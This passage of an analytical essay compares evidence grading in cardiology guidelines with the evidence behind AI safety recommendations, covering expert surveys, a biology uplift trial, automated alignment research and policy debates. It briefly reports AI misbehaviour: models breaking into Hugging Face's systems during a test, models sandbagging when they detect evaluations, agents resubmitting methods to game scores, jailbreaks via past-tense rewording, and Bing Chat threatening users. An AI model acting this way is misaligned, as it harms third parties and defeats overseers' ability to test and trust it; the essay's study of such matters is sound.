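| Median follow-up | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Main outcome | Death or heart attack | Death, heart attack or hospital stay for heart failure | Death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure or dangerous rhythm |
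| With beta-blocker | 7.9% | 7.5% | 14.2% |
| Without | 8.3% | 7.3% | 16.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.79 to 1.16) | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.22) | 0.85 (0.75 to 0.98) |

REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT found no benefit from beta-blockers, but BETAMI-DANBLOCK found a modest one. Most of that benefit came from fewer heart attacks (5.0% with beta-blockers against 6.7% without), while deaths were almost equal (4.2% against 4.4%). The three trials counted different outcomes and enrolled somewhat different patients.

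Researchers then pooled individual patients' records to separate the two groups that the trials had partly mixed. Among 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, death, heart attack or heart failure occurred in 8.1% with a beta-blocker and 8.3% without (hazard ratio 0.97, interval 0.87 to 1.07). A benefit as large as the one in 1982 is therefore unlikely for these patients. Among 1,885 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%, the figures were 10.7% and 14.4% (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.58 to 0.97), so these patients probably do benefit. The retests didn't cover patients below 40%, for whom the case for beta-blockers remains strong.

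The old trials were therefore right about their own patients, who included people with both strong and weak hearts and had few other treatments available. Panels kept applying the average result to later patients, who had less and less in common with those in the trials. Gholami and colleagues mention the same danger in gastroenterology, where better standard care can weaken the effect of an older treatment.

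If a future panel stops recommending beta-blockers for patients with normal heart function, reviewers using Neuman's method will count a downgrade or an omission, as they would for an opinion that was wrong from the start. They would also track each recommendation through only one revision, so they would have missed most of the 42 years between the 1982 trial and REDUCE-AMI. A level A label means that good trials once supported the advice, so the dates of those trials are worth checking too.

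## What AI safety recommendations rest on

AI safety guidance generally has no evidence labels like those in cardiology guidelines. Most of it plausibly rests on expert opinion, but there are no labels to count. A small search of preprints, which did not cover journals or government websites, found no attempt to grade individual AI safety recommendations by their evidence.

The closest thing it found is a scheme for judging safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. One of the criteria in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) is whether there is good reason to believe that a framework's measures would reduce risk. The rubric ranks controlled experiments and case studies above agreement among experts, who might be biased, but warns that scientific evidence will often not exist yet. Cardiology ranks evidence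 in the same order. The rubric judges a framework as a whole, though, and a framework may combine a well-tested filter with an untested rule about who approves a release.

Two other works classify evidence but don't apply their classifications to recommendations. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) matches types of evidence to medical evidence levels, with controlled experiments at level 2 and expert judgment at level 5. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven kinds of evidence, one of them expert-derived, for use in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A panel could start from either to label its AI safety advice.

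### Two expert surveys

Much of the published support for AI safety practices consists of experts saying they agree with them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted in April and May 2023, that invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts, 51 (55.4%) replied, answering anonymously on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

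On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had 98% agreement:

- assessing risks before deployment
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- audits of models by third parties
- red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses
- safety restrictions on how people use models
- monitoring deployed systems
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

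The only practice without majority support was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model. About 42% agreed that labs should do this, and most of the rest were neutral or unsure.

The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement, and they are probably right. People can easily agree that labs should commission audits while disagreeing on who should do them, how much access auditors should get, and what should happen if a model fails. The survey didn't collect reasons, so we can't tell whether a rating came from an experiment, an analogy with another industry or a hunch. Respondents rated the statements only once, whereas a Delphi survey would have included a second round.

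About half of the respondents (25) worked at AGI labs, whereas ACC/AHA panels don't let members with relevant industry ties vote. Lab staff were the most supportive group, with an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. But they gave lower ratings than the other groups to some practices that could slow their employers down. They gave 1.4 to pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 from everyone else, and 0.5 to notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.5 in academia and 1.0 in civil society. The groups were small, and neither difference was statistically significant.

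The 2023 survey asked what labs should do. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked whether the measures would work. They contacted 303 experts, of whom 76 replied (25%). Only six of the 76 worked in industry. The experts rated 27 measures against four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The paper gives priority to eight of the measures:

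| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees and similar governance structures | 59–79% |
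| Risk thresholds that force a halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure was required by law, carried out well by companies and overseen by a capable regulator. This is like asking doctors whether a drug would work if every patient took every dose. The answers are therefore weak evidence of what a voluntary or badly run version would achieve, and most of these measures were voluntary in 2024.

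The two surveys agree about testing, audits and incident reports, but the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Uuk and colleagues list a 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues, apparently the first survey, as a source for 15 of the 27 measures. One of their criteria for including a measure was that experts had already recommended it for similar risks, so a measure that was popular in 2023 was more likely to be on the 2024 list.

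### Evidence that the measures work

Many of these practices have since spread. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 16 developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. California law now sets requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The 2026 report is the second in a series that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. More than 100 experts contributed, and it covers evidence published before December 2025. It makes no policy recommendations, so it is closer to a medical panel's evidence review than to a guideline. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice remains limited, partly because too few people report incidents or monitor systems.

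The evidence is better for technical safeguards, which researchers can test by experiment. Removing harmful material from training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, for example, although this seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But the experiments also show how the safeguards fail. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks that made leading models break their developers' rules. Developers' own figures show the success rate of one type of attack, prompt injection, falling between May 2024 and August 2025 but still relatively high. (In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads.)

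Most of the evidence on organisational practices is about whether companies follow them. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on compliance with the safety frameworks have been limited. They also cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept some better than others. Even if every company complied, we wouldn't know whether the frameworks prevented any harm.

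The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is closer to a guideline because it tells companies what to do. Signing is voluntary, and 27 companies had signed by December 2025. For the most advanced models, the Code covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security, and reports of serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to help companies comply with the AI Act, so the topics it covers come from legal duties. They don't explain how the drafters chose particular measures or what evidence supported each one. A legal duty to reduce a risk is a good reason to include some measure against it, but it doesn't show that the chosen measure works.

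Policymakers may also count more things as evidence than a cardiology panel would. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience, which can inform policy before any harm has occurred. Most of this evidence would probably be level C in cardiology. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks, and argue that regulation should first aim to help people find and study them.

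### Six recommendations with cardiology-style levels

Without a published count, the best available test is to grade a few recommendations by hand. The table applies the current ACC/AHA evidence levels to six measures that appear in the surveys or in the 2026 report. The grades are illustrative, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Recommendation | Illustrative level | Main reason |
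|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities before release | C-LD (limited data) | Studies have checked how well test results predict real use, with discouraging results |
| Release powerful models in stages | C-EO (expert opinion) | The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how problems come to light |
| Commission outside audits before release | C-EO | Experts strongly agree, but auditors have no standard methods |
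| Report safety incidents | C-EO | Experts point to aviation, which is indirect evidence |
| Publish risk thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them | C-EO | Companies define thresholds differently, and outsiders have rarely checked compliance |
| Train models to resist known attacks ("adversarial training") | B-R (randomized) for resisting those attacks; C-LD for reducing misuse | Researchers can run controlled experiments, but the outcome is a test score |

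For the first five measures, Bengio and colleagues report no study that compares the harm done with and without the measure. Testing gets a slightly higher level than the other four because researchers have at least studied the tests. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. The models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so the benchmarks missed the problem. As with heart scans, a recommendation to test depends on how accurate the test is and what people do with the result.

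Incident reporting could be rated C-LD if a panel accepted aviation's record as indirect evidence. Several of Uuk and colleagues' respondents compared AI incident reporting to aviation's. But AI incidents can be harder to detect than aircraft crashes. For example, the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI was involved.

Adversarial training is the hardest recommendation to grade. A developer can train one copy of a model on examples of attacks, leave an identical copy alone, and then attack both. Because the copies start out identical, the comparison has no confounding and is in that respect cleaner than a trial in patients. That seems to justify at least B-R. A strict panel could object that resisting known attacks is only a surrogate for preventing misuse, much as suppressing extra heartbeats was a surrogate for preventing deaths in CAST. Attackers also keep inventing new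 attacks, so results from older ones may not hold.

Four of the six recommendations rest on opinion alone, which fits the expectation. But six hand-picked examples can't give an overall percentage, and the result depends on which kinds of recommendation are included. Only about five of Uuk and colleagues' 27 measures change how a model is trained or filter its text. Most of the others concern audits, access, reporting and company governance, which are closer to the ESC's advice on fuel taxes than to its advice on drugs. A list made up mainly of training methods would include many more recommendations backed by experiments. The expectation is therefore probably right for advice on how companies should be run and wrong for much of the technical advice.

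A panel using GRADE might call the first recommendation a good practice statement and leave it out of the count. No respondent to the 2023 survey disagreed with testing for dangerous capabilities, and few people would defend releasing a powerful model untested. But this agreement covers only the general advice to test. Informed people disagree about which tests to run and what result should stop a release.

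### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Randomized trials are possible in AI safety. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make dangerous viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks. Their only instruction was safety training and a session on using AI.

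The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI help succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

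With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The other results lean slightly towards AI being useful. When growing cells, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

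Hong and colleagues provide one well-designed randomized trial, enough to support, at level B-R, the narrow claim that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a very large advantage in the laboratory. The trial addresses the size of a risk, but it can't show whether any safeguard works, because the researchers used models with their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. Testing the filters would take a third group using the same models with the filters on. If AI help makes little difference, the filters would have little to prevent, so detecting their effect would take a much larger trial.

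The trial also helps in judging other evidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology problems they could solve at a computer, and AI help raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. A panel that had seen only the computer tasks might have concluded that AI also gives beginners a large advantage in the laboratory, although under GRADE it would have had to mark that evidence down for indirectness.

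Developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025, so the result may already be out of date. The 1982 beta-blocker trial also became outdated, but only after decades.

### Automated researchers and training fixes

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported experiments on safeguards themselves in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, one of them through its fellowship programme. They asked whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten "alignment failures", or behaviours a model's developers do not intend. These include deception, giving in to harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

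For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, each measured by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. If any benchmark failed to improve, the combined score was zero. The researchers rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

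The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. If all 150 were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high by luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and guard against it with another benchmark that the agents never saw. On that benchmark, the top method still beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in longer test conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

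In two runs of the full system on sycophancy, the best methods closed about 23% and 29% of the gap, a real improvement that left most of the failure in place.

The researchers also compared the agents with 28 experts, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. The experts' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero.

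This is a rare measurement of how often expert opinion about a safety measure turns out to be right, and the result was poor. The test was harsh, though. The experts had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't try it out, while the agents could learn from each failed attempt. A single benchmark without improvement was also enough for a score of zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison of people and machines, and they suggest that researchers could refine the methods the agents find. The result does suggest that an expert's untested idea for a training fix deserves about as much confidence as an untested treatment in medicine.

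A panel could use the study to support a recommendation such as "train on the model's own corrected answers to reduce sycophancy". The experiments are controlled, and other researchers can check them because the code and benchmarks are public. But the outcomes are test scores, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training. The main experiments used small models. In a separate test, the agents raised the score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, but they had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

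A developer also has an interest in showing that its product can do safety research, as a drug company has in showing that its drug works. Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code for rule-breaking and reviewed the agents' logs for cheating. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, most of them because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. An independent group would need to repeat the work before a panel could treat it as more than a promising trial by a manufacturer.

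The success may not carry over to the parts of safety research that benchmarks don't cover. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks in alignment research are vague and hard to supervise. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers could become confident in an unsafe model. The paper doesn't measure how often this would happen. Chen and colleagues' results can't show it either, since they chose failures that already had benchmarks, partly because errors are easier to catch there.

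## What the medical record implies for AI safety guidance

Medical panels have spent decades giving advice without trials, and AI safety panels could borrow several of their lessons. Some apply almost unchanged, but others depend on things that medicine has and AI safety mostly lacks, such as large numbers of patients and agreement on what counts as a bad result.

### Opinion as a basis for advice

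Only about one in ten recommendations in cardiology guidelines has the top evidence label, but cardiologists are probably right to use the guidelines because they have to treat patients anyway. Similarly, an AI company that has finished training a model has to decide whether to release it, with or without published advice.

The comparison is weaker for risks that nobody has observed. A cardiologist's opinion draws on the outcomes of real patients, even if the cardiologist remembers them selectively. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risks as uneven. It is robust for some harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for risks from future systems it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. An expert on loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, therefore relies mainly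 on argument, whereas a fraud investigator can report cases.

Such an argument may still be right. But the doctors who expected drugs for extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths had a plausible argument and experience with thousands of patients, and they were wrong. The medical record supports relying on expert opinion where the experts have seen outcomes, but it provides much less evidence about opinion on events that have never happened.

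### Showing what a recommendation rests on

Labeling advice by the strength of its evidence is the lesson that transfers best, because a panel can do it however strong or weak the evidence is. The illustrative grading of six AI measures fit in a short table. AI panels could also avoid cardiology's mistake of putting expert opinion and weak studies under the same letter.

The labels would also need to rate two claims separately. A doctor who recommends a treatment for heart attacks doesn't have to show that heart attacks happen, but an AI safety recommendation often depends on showing both that a risk is real and that the measure reduces it. The evidence for one can be much better than for the other. Criminals already use AI-generated content for fraud, so that risk is well documented. The case for watermarks, which are meant to identify such content, is weaker because people can often remove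 them. For measures against loss of control, both claims rest mainly on theory and laboratory work.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a way to rate how plausible a risk is by combining the quality of the evidence with its direction. A risk is "highly plausible" if high-quality evidence supports it and "highly implausible" if high-quality evidence counts against it. A panel could print that rating beside a separate one for the measure meant to reduce the risk.

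A label also depends on an honest search for evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that public comments bring to US federal agencies making AI policy. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who cite evidence that narrows the choice to a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who cite evidence that widens it. A comment with many citations could come from either. Readers of the European cardiology guidelines also have difficulty telling whether the evidence was chosen selectively, since most of those panels didn't declare a systematic search. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes eight principles for researchers, including transparency and regular audits of their own uncertainty, and guideline panels could adopt similar ones.

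### Matching strength to evidence

GRADE lets a panel make a strong recommendation on weak evidence in a few situations, mostly those where the panel would have little to regret if it were wrong. The same test works for AI, and Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process regulation helps in applying it. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process.

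Suppose a panel recommends that developers register their largest models with a government, and the feared risk turns out not to exist. The companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork. If the panel had instead recommended a ban on releasing those models, the public would have lost the models' benefits. The panel could reasonably recommend registration strongly, giving the small burden as its reason. A ban would need better evidence, or a much more detailed explanation of why waiting for evidence is too dangerous.

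Supporters of strict measures might point to GRADE's exception for treatments with an uncertain benefit and a possibly catastrophic harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* follows the related precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone measures to prevent irreversible harm. But the danger of combining two anti-clotting drugs is bleeding, which doctors have seen many times, while with advanced AI the harm itself may be uncertain. The exception fits best where researchers have demonstrated at least some of the steps that would lead to the catastrophe.

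Precautions can also have side effects. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face couldn't use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. The Trump administration had required the American companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Those limits may have prevented attacks that nobody heard about, so one case can't show that they did more harm than good. A panel recommending them would still have to count the loss to defenders, as it would count a drug's side effects.

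### Expecting advice to change

In cardiology, the next edition of a guideline changed or dropped about one in four strong recommendations based on expert opinion. Nobody has measured the equivalent rate for AI safety guidance, and the cardiology rate can't be applied to it because that rate depends partly on how medical panels edit their guidelines.

AI safety guidance will probably go out of date at a higher rate than clinical guidance. Some governance rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's performance by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question, which these thresholds don't count. Bengio and colleagues say that this may make the thresholds less effective. Casper and colleagues think that thresholds may still be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate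 models themselves, and that a mistake matters less if crossing the threshold triggers only paperwork.

Neuman and colleagues warned about turning weakly supported advice into measures of doctors' quality. Their warning applies more strongly to AI law, because a legislature can take years to pass or amend a law, while a medical society can rewrite its own guideline. Legislators could put the general duty in the law and the technical details in a code that experts can revise, with a review date and a note of what evidence would change each recommendation. But lobbyists may also find a code easier to weaken.

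### Using the gaps to choose research

Panels that label their advice by strength of evidence also give researchers a list of what to test. Such a list doesn't pay for trials or make anyone run them. Cardiologists have had one since at least 2009, and the share of their recommendations with the top evidence label has hardly risen.

AI researchers have started to write lists of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records points on which researchers from around the world agree, and the version published as Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a section on research priorities by policy area. These lists are useful, but they start from what researchers agree is interesting or urgent, rather than from recommendations that a panel has made without supporting evidence. A panel that had recommended outside audits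 on opinion alone, for example, would ask for research on whether audits catch problems that developers miss.

The main obstacle to better evidence also differs. In medicine it is usually money, because few funders want to test an old treatment. In AI it is access, because developers hold much of the relevant information. Bengio and colleagues note that only the companies know what went into a model's training data, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on many internal tests. Most researchers cannot afford to repeat the work independently, since the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for governments to set up developer reporting that generates evidence. Without something like it, many gaps will stay open however clearly panels describe them.

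### Trials of models, people and organisations

Comparing copies of a model with and without a safeguard takes little time or money. Chen and colleagues' agents tried far more training methods than the treatments any cardiologist could test on patients. So a low share of well-tested recommendations would be harder to excuse for technical safeguards than for medicine.

Trials of how people use AI take about as much effort as medical ones. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its result was still imprecise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out standards for such trials, meant to make the evidence behind deployment decisions more credible.

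Rules for companies are much harder to test, because there are so few companies. Suppose six of 12 developers, chosen at random, adopted a new rule. Over the next year, three of the six without the rule had a serious incident, and none of the others did. If the rule did nothing, chance would still put all three incidents in the same group 18% of the time. If no company with the rule had an incident, at least five of the six without it would need to have one for the result to pass the usual 5% test. In practice, the companies would also copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, which would make the rule's effect harder to measure.

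It is even harder to tell whether a rule prevents rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that a decade will pass without one. A rule that halves the risk raises that chance to 95%. Ten years without a disaster are therefore almost no evidence about whether the rule works. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if every flight had had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, there would have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

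Engineers in other fields deal with this by testing components and studying near misses. AI panels will have to do the same, so their evidence about disasters will usually be indirect.

### Results that expire

A drug approved in 1982 is the same drug today, although the patients and their other treatments have changed, but an AI model may have a successor within months, and a safeguard that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. Chen and colleagues' gains held on larger models, but only a test on the next model can show whether they will hold there. Such tests need few resources, so a panel could make its recommendation conditional on repeating them and print the model and date beside the evidence label.

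Unlike pills, AI models can sometimes tell a test from real use. According to Bengio and colleagues, this has become more common, and in some experiments models have performed below their ability during evaluations. A good test result may therefore not show how a model behaves in real use. Small changes in wording also matter, since researchers have got around some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

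### Outcomes and conflicts of interest

A trial that counts deaths gives cardiologists a result they can all use, even when they disagree about other things. AI safety has few outcomes like that. Its safety frameworks usually lack the numerical limits on acceptable risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and even a serious event can be hard to classify. A source told KQED that the Hugging Face breach was the first major example of a highly capable model escaping its limits and harming a third party. But LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the breach might not be legally reportable. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident don't apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the breach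 may meet some of these conditions but doubts that it meets all of them.

Without agreed outcomes, panels will rely on substitutes such as benchmark scores, which can mislead. In medicine, some drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths. Legal definitions also determine what researchers can later count. If the law doesn't treat a breach as an incident, it will be missing from the official data.

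Conflicts of interest are a problem in both fields, but the AI panels have fewer independent experts to choose from. About half of the respondents to the 2023 survey of safety practices worked for the companies they were advising. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading machine learning conference take on the task, and cites GRADE's framework for getting from evidence to a decision. But according to Casper and colleagues, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at that conference in 2023. They also cite a study in which most of the academic computer scientists sampled had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

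Excluding all developers' staff would exclude most of the people who have seen how the newest models behave. The International AI Safety Report used a workable compromise in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the independent writers decided what to print. Medical panels do something similar when they let a company's adviser give evidence but not vote.

### Acting before the evidence is in

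Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may impose measures that don't work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Doctors face the same choice with a new drug for a deadly disease, but they can start with some patients and learn from them. WHO's cautious recommendation of bedaquiline for tuberculosis worked that way, and better data followed within three years. A government that regulates every AI developer at once has no unregulated group for comparison.

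Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence makes the dilemma worse, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can spot a model that insults a group of people more easily than one that describes the group in subtly worse terms. There is also no data on unprecedented disasters before they happen.

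They conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass process rules. They list 15, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one. They answer the objection that these rules could lead to stricter ones by saying this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded policymakers.

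Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. By the 1960s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no comparable evidence for AI catastrophes.

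One of their targets was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, who wrote that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard. Five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. In July 2025, Bommasani and a somewhat larger group published an article in Science that is much closer to Casper's position. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. They also warn that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction.

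Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Science article, is one of the best-known critics of acting on uncertain AI risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), he and Sayash Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement will tell us whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor count as speculative the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results.

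Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is neither a record of AI catastrophes nor a precise model of them. Forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude, so a cost-benefit calculation based on them could support almost any policy. They particularly oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that this would leave many services dependent on a few models and so exposed to the same flaws. They prefer resilience, which includes better cybersecurity and screening of orders for dangerous biological materials.

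### What the disagreement is about

| | Rules that make developers document, test and report | Limits on what developers can release, before anyone has shown harm |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Pass them now, because evidence is lacking | A lack of evidence can justify waiting, but doesn't settle the matter |
| Bommasani and co-authors | Pass them now, in proportion to the burden | The risk should meet a high standard of evidence |
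| Narayanan and Kapoor | Pass them now, since they help whoever is right about AI | Generally avoid them, and invest in resilience |

All three groups would act before the evidence is complete, provided the action produces more evidence. They also largely agree on how to summarise what is known. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were in the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made agreement easier. The groups disagree about the right-hand column.

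The asteroid was easy to deal with because astronomers could see it years in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar warning with AI, since organisations will give a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. People who worry about misalignment doubt this, because a system that can recognise a test might pass it and behave differently later. That is partly an empirical question, and the finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use makes early warning less certain. The Hugging Face breach is ambiguous evidence, though one expert quoted by Common Dreams asked what more anyone needed. It happened during a test, where problems are supposed to appear, but the test itself did the damage.

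People who expect very powerful AI within a few years have the strongest reason not to wait for evidence before adopting binding rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this objection to Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants transparency laws first and binding rules once the evidence is in. If his forecasts are right, there may be no time for the second step. But the objection is only as strong as the forecasts. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post that its author clarified in January 2026, argues that many of them rest on narratives and improvised models, which a medical panel would rate as expert opinion.

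The rest of the dispute is about how much harm a wrong decision would do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a measure needs more justification if it responds to harms nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted encryption software, which criminals could use, and later gave up. Encryption then became the basis of online banking. They also think restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. Someone who expected a catastrophe might value those months highly, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run.

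They add that the two camps already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the US federal government has taken no concrete action on any of them. The dispute over release limits can't be the only reason for the inaction.

If-then commitments, which Bommasani and his co-authors recommend exploring, could be a bridge between people who disagree about whether a danger will appear, because they can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. Several developers already make such commitments in their safety frameworks, and the Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in them. OpenAI's framework has a "critical" level that triggers its strictest safeguards. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), the founder of a watchdog group said that on a plain reading the models had reached that level, while OpenAI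 didn't answer the question directly. In many drug trials, an independent committee watches the results and advises whether to stop, under rules the researchers wrote beforehand. If-then commitments would settle more arguments if someone other than the developer decided whether the condition had been met.
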